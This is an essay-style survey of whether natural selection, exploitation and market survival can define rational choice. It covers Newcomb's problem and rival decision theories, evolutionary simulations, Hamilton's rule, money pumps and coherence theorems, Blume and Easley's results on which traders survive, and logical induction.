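One-boxers do better on average once the predictor's accuracy, *p*, exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. At 90 per cent accuracy they average $900,000, compared with $101,000 for two-boxers. If the prizes were offspring and the predictor's mistakes were independent, selection would favour one-boxing above the same threshold. But if a single mistake emptied every one-boxer's box in the same generation, none of them would have offspring.

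Four decision theories treat the problem as follows.

- Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about, and treats everything the act cannot influence as fixed. It recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what they contain.
- Evidential decision theory judges an act by how well things can be expected to go, given that one performs it. It recommends one box, because taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there.
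- Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure, and asks which output would be best if every copy or accurate model of the procedure gave the same one. It recommends one box, because the prediction depends on the procedure.
- Updateless decision theory picks the policy that looks best before any evidence arrives, and then keeps to it. It also recommends one box.

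*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) gives numbers for another example in which evidential and functional decision theory disagree. Smoking is harmless in this imaginary world, but one gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Three quarters of smokers have the gene, compared with a tenth of non-smokers. The gene raises the risk of cancer from 20 to 80 per cent. If smoking is worth 5 units of utility and cancer loses 100, the average utility is −60 for smokers and −26 for non-smokers, so evidential decision theory recommends not smoking. Causal and functional decision theory recommend smoking, because abstaining would not remove the gene.

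Selection also favours smoking if the rule for choosing can vary separately from the gene. If people who inherit a rule to smoke carry the cancer gene as often as people who inherit a rule to abstain, the smokers are better off by 5. Smokers as a class may still decline because selection acts against the gene, which so many of them carry.

People judge one another's intentions, although nobody meets Newcomb's predictor in nature. In an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver offers to rescue someone stranded in a desert in exchange for $1,000, payable when they reach town. The driver correctly predicts whether someone will pay 70 per cent of the time. Once in town, the passenger gains nothing by paying, so a causal reasoner who cares only about money and survival will refuse to pay. The driver therefore leaves most such people in the desert. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000,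 those who would refuse to pay lose $700,000 on average, compared with $300,700 for those who would pay.

### How selection might build a causal reasoner

Ebtekar's sketch of how selection might produce causal decision theorists begins with creatures that do not deliberate. They inherit instincts such as "always do A" or "always do B", and selection favours whichever instinct brings greater rewards.

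No genome can list the best response to every situation in a complicated environment, so a procedure that works out responses as needed has an advantage. A creature with such a procedure imagines being the kind of agent who responds with A and simulates the results. It then does the same for B, prefers the results of B, and therefore chooses B. Ebtekar thinks free will consists in this comparison.

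The argument supports causal decision theory only if the simulation starts at the moment of choice. The contents of the boxes are then already fixed, so the creature will take both. If the creature instead imagines having been the kind of agent who takes one box, the simulation includes the predictor examining that agent and filling the box. The second simulation is a better guide to how the creature's competitors fare, because a competitor with an instinct to take one box finds the million most of the time. A creature that copied its most successful competitor would therefore take one box.

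The two simulations agree when an agent's disposition affects the outcome only through the act itself. A berry is equally nutritious whether or not anyone predicted that a bird would eat it, so selection could produce causal reasoners for much of ordinary life. Ebtekar picked causal decision theory because it is the easiest to analyse, but makes an exception for settings like Newcomb's problem.

### When like meets like

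Even when nobody predicts anything, selection can also favour acts that causal reasoning rejects if similar individuals tend to meet. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), the philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that the right framework for such cases is the one Richard Jeffrey developed for individual choice. Jeffrey presented it in *The Logic of Decision*, the founding work of evidential decision theory.

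If members of a population meet at random, a strategy's fitness is its average payoff against the whole population. If they don't, the average has to use the partners that users of the strategy actually meet. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, writes the fitness of a strategy *B* as

*F*(*B*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> pr(*A*<sub>i</sub> | *B*) *V*(*B*, *A*<sub>i</sub>),

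where *V*(*B*, *A*<sub>i</sub>) is the payoff to *B* against a partner using *A*<sub>i</sub>, and pr(*A*<sub>i</sub> | *B*) is the probability of meeting such a partner for someone using *B*. Evidential decision theory weights outcomes in the same way, by their probability given the act.

In a donation game, for example, a helper pays a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*, and a selfish animal gives nothing. Helpers receive *b* whenever their partner is also a helper, so their average payoff is *b* pr(helper | helper) − *c*. Selfish animals average *b* pr(helper | selfish). Subtracting the second from the first shows that helping spreads when

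*rb* > *c*, where *r* = pr(helper | helper) − pr(helper | selfish).

The quantity *r* measures assortment, which is how much more likely helpers are than selfish animals to be paired with a helper. The condition is called Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. In simple cases, *r* equals the degree of kinship, which is one half for full siblings.

With *r* = 0.5, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *rb* is 1.5 and helping spreads. If helpers make up half of the population, three quarters of their partners are helpers, compared with one quarter of selfish animals' partners. Helpers then average 2.25 − 1 = 1.25, and selfish animals 0.75. If these payoffs are added to a baseline of one offspring, the share of helpers rises from 50 to about 56 per cent in one generation. Between grandparents and grandchildren, *r* is one quarter, so with the same *b* and *c*, *rb* would be only 0.75 and helping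 would not spread. Under random pairing, *r* is zero and selfish animals always have more offspring than helpers.

An animal that cared only about its own payoff and reasoned causally would never help, because helping lowers its payoff by 1 and cannot change which partner it has. But a causal reasoner with different values would help. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) considers an animal whose utility is its own payoff plus *r* times its partner's. Whatever the partner does, helping changes this animal's utility by *rb* − *c*, which is 0.5 in the example, so the animal helps exactly when selection favours helping.

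Selection on behaviour can produce the same helping behaviour either by changing how animals reason or by making them care about their relatives, so the success of helpers does not by itself show that selection favours evidential decision theory. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* even argues that the usual account of kin selection, which credits an animal with its effects on its relatives, has the same structure as causal decision theory. It also argues that this account separates causes more clearly than one based on the animal's own average payoff.

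But caring about relatives does not always produce the behaviour that selection favours. In one of Skyrms's examples, two defectors get 2 each, two cooperators get 3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. If everyone always meets a clone, cooperators get 3 and defectors get 2, so selection favours cooperation. But an animal that gave its clone's payoff the same weight as its own would count 6 for joint cooperation and 8 for defecting against a cooperator, so it would defect if it expected its clone to cooperate. The rule fails here because how much an animal loses by cooperating depends on what its partner does. Okasha and Martens accordingly limit their result to games in which the effects of each player's choice on the payoffs add up.

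### Topper's simulation

Topper put decision theories into direct competition. His first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. This is a donation game in which everyone starts with 4 and each cooperator gives up 3 so that the other player gets 6.

The population has 10,000 agents, divided equally between defectors, unconditional cooperators and followers of functional decision theory. The defectors stand in for causal reasoners, who would always defect in a single round. In each generation the program pairs agents at random 100 times. Before each game, an agent receives a signal that identifies its partner's type correctly 90 per cent of the time. The program then copies 1 per cent of the agents, with high scorers more likely to be copied, and removes 1 per cent,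 with low scorers more likely to be removed. It also gives 0.1 per cent a new type at random.

At first, functional agents cooperated when the signal identified their partner as another functional agent, and defected otherwise. They averaged 6.8 in the first generation, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators, and came to dominate the population. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs. When signals were no more than 60 per cent accurate, cooperating was too risky, so functional agents behaved exactly like defectors and had no advantage. They began to win when accuracy reached about 65 per cent.

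Topper's second game is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the larger box only if it thinks the agent would leave the smaller prize behind on seeing both boxes full. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and an accuracy of 99 per cent, functional agents average 9,910 and causal agents 1,100. Functional agents soon took over, even in a run that started with only causal agents, where functional agents could arise only by mutation. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, functional agents quickly dominated three of six runs.

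In the last game, each agent picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two thirds of the average. Functional agents expect other functional agents to pick the same number as they do. Causal agents ignore other causal agents and base their guesses only on the functional agents and the agents who choose at random. When the three types are equally common, causal agents guess 23.68 and functional agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. The population settled at about 78 per cent functional and 22 per cent causal, because once the random guessers had almost disappeared, both other types guessed zero.

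The design made much of this outcome inevitable. Topper programmed functional agents to make the same choice when they receive the same signal, and they cooperate only when they calculate that doing so benefits them, so, as he observes, they can do better than the defectors but not worse. He also grants that his causal agents reason rather shallowly in the guessing game. He left out evidential decision theory because it is unpopular, but its followers would also cooperate with sufficiently similar partners. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore cannot show that selection favours functional decision theory in particular.

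The signals also can't be faked. If they could be, a mutant that always defected but gave off a functional agent's signal would average 9.4 against functional agents, who average 6.7 against one another. Such mutants would spread until functional agents found it too risky to cooperate.

Mutation also matters when defectors start as a large majority. In Topper's simulation of the Prisoner's Dilemma, functional agents eventually won from this starting point, but with mutation switched off, defectors continued to outnumber them by about nine to one. Functional agents began to cooperate only when they were about as common as defectors. Until then the two types behaved alike, so mutation and chance must have produced the early growth in functional agents. The simulation still shows that agents who respond to reliable signs of similarity can displace agents who ignore them.

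### Policies fixed before birth

Some people have suggested that evolution favours something close to updateless decision theory. A mutation creates an inherited policy, which selection tests over whole lifetimes. The survivors will act as if they were keeping a commitment they would have wanted to make before birth, even when breaking it would now be better for them.

Revenge is a plausible example. Suppose a thief takes 3 units of food from an animal, and attacking the thief afterwards uses up 1 more unit and recovers nothing. If thieves can tell which animals retaliate, they might rob vengeful animals on one occasion in ten and placid animals on six in ten. Placid animals then lose 1.8 units per occasion on average, and vengeful animals lose only 0.4. Vengeful animals don't need to think about hypothetical thefts, because anger produces the right behaviour. A causal reasoner might also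 retaliate to discourage future thieves, so the updateless explanation adds something only when revenge won't deter them.

The suggestion also fits the donation game. A gene for helping siblings is a policy that both siblings often carry, so its carriers receive help as well as give it. Functional and updateless decision theory would extend this reasoning to any two agents with the same decision procedure, but selection favours cooperation only when the correlation between the players' choices survives a mutation. Suppose two unrelated species have evolved identical procedures and their members play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating, since each player's choice will match the other's. But if a mutation makes one animal defect, its partners in the other species will keep cooperating, and the mutant's descendants will spread. Among siblings,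 the same mutation would often be present in both and deprive its carriers of help.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they end up with less money. The selection-based definition adopts the reasoning behind this challenge, because it measures rationality by success. Selection has to compare policies, since an animal inherits ways of responding and not individual acts. A policy's fitness depends on everything that happens to its carriers, including what a predictor did before they chose. But part of the decision theorists' dispute was whether to evaluate policies or acts.

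Causal theorists can accept that one-boxers do better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is still irrational when the time comes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. He adds that a person bound by such a commitment no longer makes a decision when facing the boxes and only carries out a plan. If selection produces committed one-boxers, a causal theorist can regard them as the product of a good plan without calling one-boxing a good choice.

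David Lewis gave the best-known reply to the taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers never had a chance to take a million, because the predictor rewarded foolishness in advance and so "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis did not think this refuted his opponents. He tried to construct a reverse case, in which a predictor announces a reward for whatever evidential decision theory forbids. He found the case contradictory, because evidential decision theory recommends the rewarded act once people believe the announcement. One-boxers can therefore keep treating expected riches as the mark of rational choice while two-boxers deny it, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff. *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the argument from riches does not settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

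Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer about which long-run comparison is fair. Both accept these average winnings when the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time:

| Choice | Boxes filled as they are for one-boxers | Boxes filled as they are for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

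The one-boxer compares $900,000 with $101,000, because those are the sums the two kinds of people earn. The two-boxer compares the figures within a column, where both players have the same opportunities and taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Gallow's two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth rather than ending up with it.

Natural selection favours whichever type fares better, which is the same comparison one-boxers make between themselves and two-boxers. The green beetles in the earlier example flourish because birds overlook them, and biologists count that advantage as part of their fitness. But nobody thinks a beetle is rational for being green. Wells makes a similar point in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen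 to take one box and others take both, the one-boxers will be much richer, although each of them leaves $1,000 behind for no reason.

A defender of the selection-based definition has a good answer to Bluecomb. A mutation that made blue-eyed people take both boxes would not change their eyes, so they would keep the million and gain $1,000. Selection there favours blue eyes and two-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, a mutation for taking both boxes changes the disposition that the predictor detects, so people with it usually lose the million. Wells imagines a predictor that looks for a feature of the brain that one-boxers tend to have. If people could have that feature and still take both boxes, selection would favour those who did. By this definition, then, one-boxing is rational only if its success cannot be separated from that way of choosing.

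This answer does not imply that selection favours evidential decision theory. Wells describes another game in which a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. Players can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor who has foreseen their choice controls a light. The light is always on if the box contains the cheque and the player will take it for free, and always off if the box contains the bill and the player will pay. Otherwise, another coin toss determines whether the light is on. Players may look at the light before choosing or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

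If the predictor never errs, an evidential theorist who looks at the light will pay for the box whether the light is on or off. When it is on, paying guarantees a net gain of $3,000, because the light is never on when the player will pay and the box contains the bill. Taking the box for free carries a one in three chance of the bill and gains about $2,667 on average. But someone who pays on both signals loses $2,000 on average. Evidential theorists foresee this, so they pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then take the box for free and lose $1,000 on average. Causal theorists look at the light, take the box for free, and gain $1,000 on average. Everyone has the same chance of a cheque, and selection favours the causal theorists.

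Selection thus disfavours causal decision theory in one game and evidential decision theory in another. In both it favours the policy with the highest average payoff, which can require acts that look absurd. Wells considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which players can look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. Evidential theorists know that they would take both boxes after looking, so with a 90 per cent accurate predictor they would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. Players who look for free and take only the opaque box, whatever they see, end up richer on average, although some of them see that it is empty and still leave the $1,000 in the other box. Wells treats it as common ground that leaving the money is insane, but a defender of the definition has to call it rational wherever the predictor rewards the policy that includes it.

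The defender could avoid such verdicts by specifying idealised selection differently. If the environments contain no predictors, or if the boxes are filled without regard to who will open them, two-boxers get $1,000 more each time and selection favours them. If the environments are mixed, the result depends on the proportions. Suppose that a 99 per cent accurate predictor fills some of the boxes, a coin toss decides the rest, and players cannot tell which. One-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers when the predictor fills the boxes and $1,000 less when the coin decides, so selection favours them if the predictor is involved in more than about one case in a thousand. Someone therefore has to decide how common predictors are in the idealised environment before selection can settle the dispute, although Ebtekar wanted selection to settle it without relying on anyone's ideas about rationality.

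## Exploitation and markets as idealised selection

Rivals might provide a less arbitrary test of rationality than natural environments do. Whether selection favours one-boxing depends on how often agents happen to meet predictors, but rivals look for weaknesses. If a pattern of choice lets rivals take an agent's resources for nothing, selection should remove it wherever a rival is clever enough to notice it.

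### Money pumps

The standard example of exploitation involves a person with circular preferences, who will pay to swap tea for coffee, coffee for cocoa and cocoa for tea. In *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) describes an outsider who charges such a person $1 for each swap. After three swaps, the person has the original item back and $3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump because the outsider can then start again.

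Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

An agent can lose in this way without an opponent. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone whose preferences among three cities form a circle wastes a lot of money on taxis. But selection against such preferences is much faster when rivals exploit them. Suppose each member of a population starts with 100 units of resources and leaves offspring in proportion to what it has at the end of its life. Members meet in random pairs, and a trader who meets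 an agent with circular preferences takes 3 units from it. If traders make up a share *p* of the population, they end with 100 + 3(1 − *p*) units on average, and the agents with circular preferences end with 100 − 3*p*. The difference is always 3 units, and traders who start as 1 per cent of the population become half of it in about 155 generations. If there were no traders, and agents with circular preferences lost 3 units by chance in one lifetime out of ten, agents without the flaw would need about 1,500 generations to spread as far.

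David Udell makes a similar argument in *Agency and Coherence*. He imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes. Each reflex turns one local situation into another with some probability. Most sets of reflexes are wasteful. Some replicators turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Others reach a situation by an unreliable route when a more reliable one exists. A few never undo their own work, and if the situation they work towards helps them reproduce, they will spread. Udell argues that once these coherent replicators are common, the incoherent ones become "pools of resources" for them to exploit.

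The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a broader claim, in a passage that Udell quotes. He considers an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. An "outer optimizer", a process such as evolution or training that shapes the agent from outside, will tend to remove habits like this. As it does so, the agent's separate habits become consistent with one another, and the whole agent comes to resemble one that maximises utility, even if no part of it enforces the consistency. Yudkowsky compares this to arithmetic, where a long chain of correct steps ends in a truth about numbers although nothing in the reasoner's head checks each step against all the numbers.

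Coherence can also slow an agent down, as a commenter on Udell's post points out. Suppose a coherent agent takes one unit of time for each step of a task, while a rival takes 0.99 units but makes an error on 1 per cent of steps. If a single error ruins the attempt, the rival wins only when it makes no errors. Its chance of completing 68 steps without one is 0.99<sup>68</sup>, or about 50.5 per cent, so it wins most races of up to 68 steps. The commenter adds that this calculation no longer applies once coherent agents can exploit incoherent ones, but a coherent agent has to evolve first.

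The result depends on selection favouring whoever finishes first. If selection instead favoured whoever completed the most tasks over a long period, the hasty agent would have no advantage at any task length. On ten-step tasks, it would complete about 9 per cent fewer than the careful agent, assuming failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

### Selection theorems

Arguments like Udell's describe a tendency. *Selection Theorems*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), proposes a research programme to replace them with proofs. A selection theorem is a result about the kind of agent that evolution, AI training or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth wants such theorems to reveal an agent's "type signature", which covers the agent's parts (such as goals and a model of the world), what information passes between them, and how they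 relate to the physical system that contains them. Each theorem usually assumes some of this structure and derives the rest.

*Understanding Selection Theorems* illustrates the idea with two cleaning robots. One rates a room as cleaner with polish on the floor when there is none, and cleaner without polish once it is there, so it keeps applying and removing polish. The other ranks the possible states of the room in a fixed order, so it polishes the floor and moves on. A designer who keeps the better prototypes will end up with robots that have consistent goals, whether or not the designer thinks about consistency.

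The best-known selection theorems are the coherence theorems. In a simplified version, they assume that

- selection favours agents that gain more of some resource, such as money, which observers can measure and agents can exchange;
- agents distinguish between possible states of the world;
- every action is a bet, which may cost resources now and pays out according to the state of the world;
- agents have some means of choosing between bets.

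*Understanding Selection Theorems* concludes from these assumptions that the best decision-maker is equivalent to one that maximises the expected amount of the resource. Other kinds of agent lose out in competition. The theorem doesn't assume that agents have probabilities or a utility function, so it might explain where these come from. But it does assume a resource, and nature has no obvious equivalent of money. Organisms can't exchange reproductive fitness, which is a label that biologists apply to them. The conclusion also requires the average to be the right measure of success, which it isn't when gains compound and agents share their risks.

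DragonGod's review of Wentworth's post lists further assumptions about preferences. They must stay the same over time, not depend on how the agent reached its present situation, and cover every pair of options. Human preferences often fail these conditions, and so do those of financial markets, which are nevertheless hard to exploit. Wentworth agrees that existing coherence theorems do not fit real agents well, and sees this as a reason to look for better theorems.

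A theorem of this sort may prove that a better strategy exists, but some other process must still select it. Real selection may never find or keep that strategy, so the conclusion is safest for idealised selection.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety often cite theorems for the claim that an agent risks pursuing dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the cited theorems and argues that none of them establishes the claim.

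The most famous of them, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms: transitivity, independence, a technical condition called continuity, and completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Neither this theorem nor Savage's is about losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

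Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If they still have no preference, there is a gap in their preferences, and no utility function can represent those preferences.

A gap may leave someone open to a money pump, but their preferences don't force them to make every trade in it. Someone with the egg and a dollar might swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar worse off. Thornley suggests that such agents follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would keep the album. He proves that this policy never requires agents to act against their preferences, provided that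 their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can predict what they will do later.

An agent that follows Thornley's policy cannot be exploited, so exploitation alone will not eliminate it, but selection still could. If an egg helps its owner leave more descendants than an album does, a rival that always takes the egg will spread, even if nobody exploits the agent's preferential gap. Natural selection therefore favours agents that rank goods by their effect on fitness. The money pump argument does not show that agents face this pressure. It also doesn't favour any particular goal, because an agent that consistently gave away everything it owned would be impossible to exploit and would still die out.

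One commenter on Thornley's post answered the title by proving a small coherence theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another. If the agent never loses money on a series of switches that ends where it began, then its preferences cannot form a cycle of three. An agent that would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, must demand payment to go from the third to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, while the usual claim is that the agent must have a utility function. The commenter acknowledged that putting a price on every switch already assumes completeness. Thornley and the commenter agreed that there is a theorem about agents with complete and transitive preferences, but disagreed about whether omitting those conditions was a serious error or normal shorthand.

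A more ambitious reply is that gaps are possible but agents have a reason to fill them. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine themselves sharing a pizza. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values them at 1, 2 and 3. They swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap to anchovy and David vetoes any swap away from it, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

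Suppose John and David are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, or to have an anchovy pizza and be offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, John's average is 1.5 and David's is 2. If each agrees in advance to give up his veto, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and their averages rise to 2 and 2.5. If the second situation is twice as likely as the first, David gains nothing from giving up his veto completely. But if a coin toss decides whether he gives it up, each gains a third of a unit on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with this kind of gap in its preferences has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones, and that this process stops only when the system maximises utility.

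They acknowledge several weaknesses in the argument. It assumes that both parties have the same beliefs about future offers, that bargaining succeeds, and that neither looks ahead when trading, although both looked ahead when making the agreement. It also compares the contract only with a system that refuses every swap across a gap. Under Thornley's policy, the pair could accept anchovy for mushroom and pepperoni for anchovy, and would refuse a swap only if it left them with something worse than what they had given up. They would do as well in the example as they would with the contract, and would still have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two.

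In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell proved a result that involves no trades or opponents, in reply to the objection that nobody runs money pumps in real life. Their proof covers only a world without uncertainty.

### Exploited groups

Hanson raises a different problem, which is that the usual arguments against being exploitable apply equally to groups. Suppose Ann owns a bicycle that is worth $60 to her, and her neighbour Ben would pay $100 for it. An outsider buys it from Ann for $70 and sells it to Ben for $90. If we treat Ann and Ben as a single agent, this agent sold a bicycle, bought it back and lost $20, like the victim of a money pump. But Ann and Ben are each $10 better off by their own valuations.

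Hanson thinks groups usually benefit from this kind of exploitation. Many towns work hard to attract businesses that will "exploit" them, and he suggests that fear of exploitation by foreigners may have done more than anything else to keep poor countries poor. Once outsiders and insiders have made every profitable trade, the group behaves towards the rest of the world like a single rational agent. Exploitation therefore helps to produce rationality, so Hanson concludes that avoiding it cannot be the main reason to be rational. He thinks people may care so much about individual consistency because it signals a capable mind to potential mates.

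The parallel is imperfect, because the middleman's $20 comes out of a $40 gain that the trade creates, whereas a person with circular preferences pays $3 and gains nothing. Still, Hanson's example is a problem for anyone who infers that selection will remove an agent because it is exploitable. A village that pays middlemen may grow faster than one that shuts them out, and selection between villages would then favour the one that looks less coherent. The inference works only if what the exploiter takes reduces the agent's success by more than the exchange adds to it.

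### Which traders survive in a market

Economists have described market selection more precisely than anyone has described selection by exploitation in general. They began with firms. Critics had objected that managers lack the information to maximise profits. In 1953 Milton Friedman replied that firms whose behaviour happens to maximise returns will prosper and expand, while the others lose resources, so economists can treat the surviving firms as profit-maximisers. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) reports a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that challenges this argument. In the model, firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends are almost certain to fail eventually, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever.

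Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied traders instead of firms. In their models, a fixed set of traders live forever and bet on a series of uncertain events, so their shares of wealth change instead of their numbers. Each trader has beliefs about the events and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A trader with a discount factor of 0.96 values consumption next period at 96 per cent of the same consumption now. Markets are complete, so for every possible outcome, traders can buy a security that pays only if that outcome occurs.

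Suppose two equally patient traders with equal wealth and logarithmic utility bet on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. One believes the true probability, and the other thinks the coin is fair. Each divides their investment between heads and tails according to their beliefs, and the price of the security that pays out on heads is the average of those beliefs weighted by wealth, here 0.55. The informed trader's share of total wealth rises from 50 to about 55 per cent if the coin lands heads, and falls to about 44 per cent if it lands tails. Blume and Easley write that "the market is a Bayesian learner", and in this example a Bayesian who first gave the two traders' beliefs equal probability would revise the probability of the informed trader's belief to the same figures.

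Traders who are equally patient thus compete on accuracy alone. When patience varies too, each trader's prospects depend on a survival index. If the true probability of outcome *s* is *ρ*(*s*), and trader *i* has discount factor *β*<sub>i</sub> and believes the probability is *ρ*<sub>i</sub>(*s*), the index is

*S*<sub>i</sub> = log *β*<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>s</sub> *ρ*(*s*) log( *ρ*(*s*) / *ρ*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) ).

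The sum is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that, in complete markets, beliefs and discount factors entirely determine who survives. For repeated independent events, such as coin tosses, every trader whose index is below the highest vanishes, meaning their consumption shrinks towards zero.

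Patience can therefore make up for ignorance. In the following example, a mistaken but patient trader faces a perfectly informed but impatient one.

| Trader | Believed chance of heads | Discount factor | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 50% | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.030 |
| Informed | 60% | 0.96 | −0.041 | 0 | −0.041 |

Bad bets cost the patient trader about 2 per cent of wealth per period relative to an equally patient trader with correct beliefs. But with logarithmic utility, the patient trader spends only 1 per cent of wealth each period while the informed trader spends 4 per cent, so the patient trader eventually takes over the market. The informed trader would need a discount factor above about 0.970 to survive. As the patient trader takes over, the price of the heads security settles at 0.5, which is not the coin's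 true probability of heads.

This can take a long time. If the two start with the same consumption, the patient trader is ahead when fewer than about 62.6 per cent of the tosses are heads. The probability of this is about 70 per cent after a hundred tosses and 96 per cent after a thousand.

Attitude to risk doesn't affect which traders survive in a complete market, although cautious types outlast gamblers when a whole population shares the same risk. Traders in such a market exchange claims until no further exchange would benefit everyone involved. The ratio between two traders' marginal utilities (how much each would value a little more consumption) then depends only on their starting positions, their discount factors and the probabilities they gave to what has happened. If one trader's index is lower, the ratio of that trader's marginal utility to the other's grows without limit. Total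 resources are bounded, so the other trader's consumption is too, and their marginal utility cannot fall to zero. The first trader's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only as their consumption approaches zero. How strongly a trader dislikes risk affects how their consumption falls, but not whether it approaches zero. The proof assumes that every trader's marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and it can fail if total resources grow too quickly.

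These results partly support the selection-based definition, because the markets they describe reward good learning. According to Blume and Easley, when traders are otherwise alike, the market selects those who use Bayes' rule and gave the truth some chance from the start. Among these, it selects the traders who considered a smaller range of theories, because they learn faster. But every trader in these models maximises expected utility, so the results show that markets eliminate many expected utility maximisers, and cannot show that markets eliminate agents who don't maximise it. Standard decision theory treats patience as a matter of taste, so the informed trader in the example is not irrational by its standards. If market survival defined rationality, that trader would be irrational and the one who was permanently wrong about the coin would be rational.

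A trader with the highest index can still vanish if other traders share it. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley show that this happens when there are at least four possible outcomes and the trader's beliefs lie in the midst of the other leading traders' beliefs. Such a trader does well only while the record of outcomes stays close to its expected pattern. With four or more outcomes, random deviations eventually carry the record away from that pattern for good. The remaining traders take turns being rich, and prices never settle.

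### Incomplete markets

Real markets do not offer a security for every possible outcome. When some are missing, traders with accurate beliefs may be unable to bet on the point where others are wrong, so accuracy is no longer a reliable advantage. Blume and Easley conclude that the market selection hypothesis fails here, and that differences in traders' utility functions, which include their attitudes to risk, can affect who survives. In the example they find most compelling, from *The Market Organism*, an over-optimistic trader saves too much and ends up dominating the market.

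Other economists had argued that foolish traders can do well because they take more risk and so earn higher average returns. Blume and Easley reply that average returns do not determine survival. They also dismiss a model in which overconfident traders come to dominate, because its prices are fixed from outside, so the traders are not really trading with one another. In a real market dominated by overconfident traders, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed traders might be able to profit. A more serious difficulty is that some securities may not exist, which can leave traders with no way to profit from others' mistakes.

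### Logical induction

Idealised markets can also serve as a standard for reasoning about mathematics. Ordinary coherence is too strict here, because nobody can work out all the consequences of their beliefs. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi can reasonably assign a 10 per cent probability to its being 7, even though the digit is already determined. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard called logical induction. They treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which imaginary traders can buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses.

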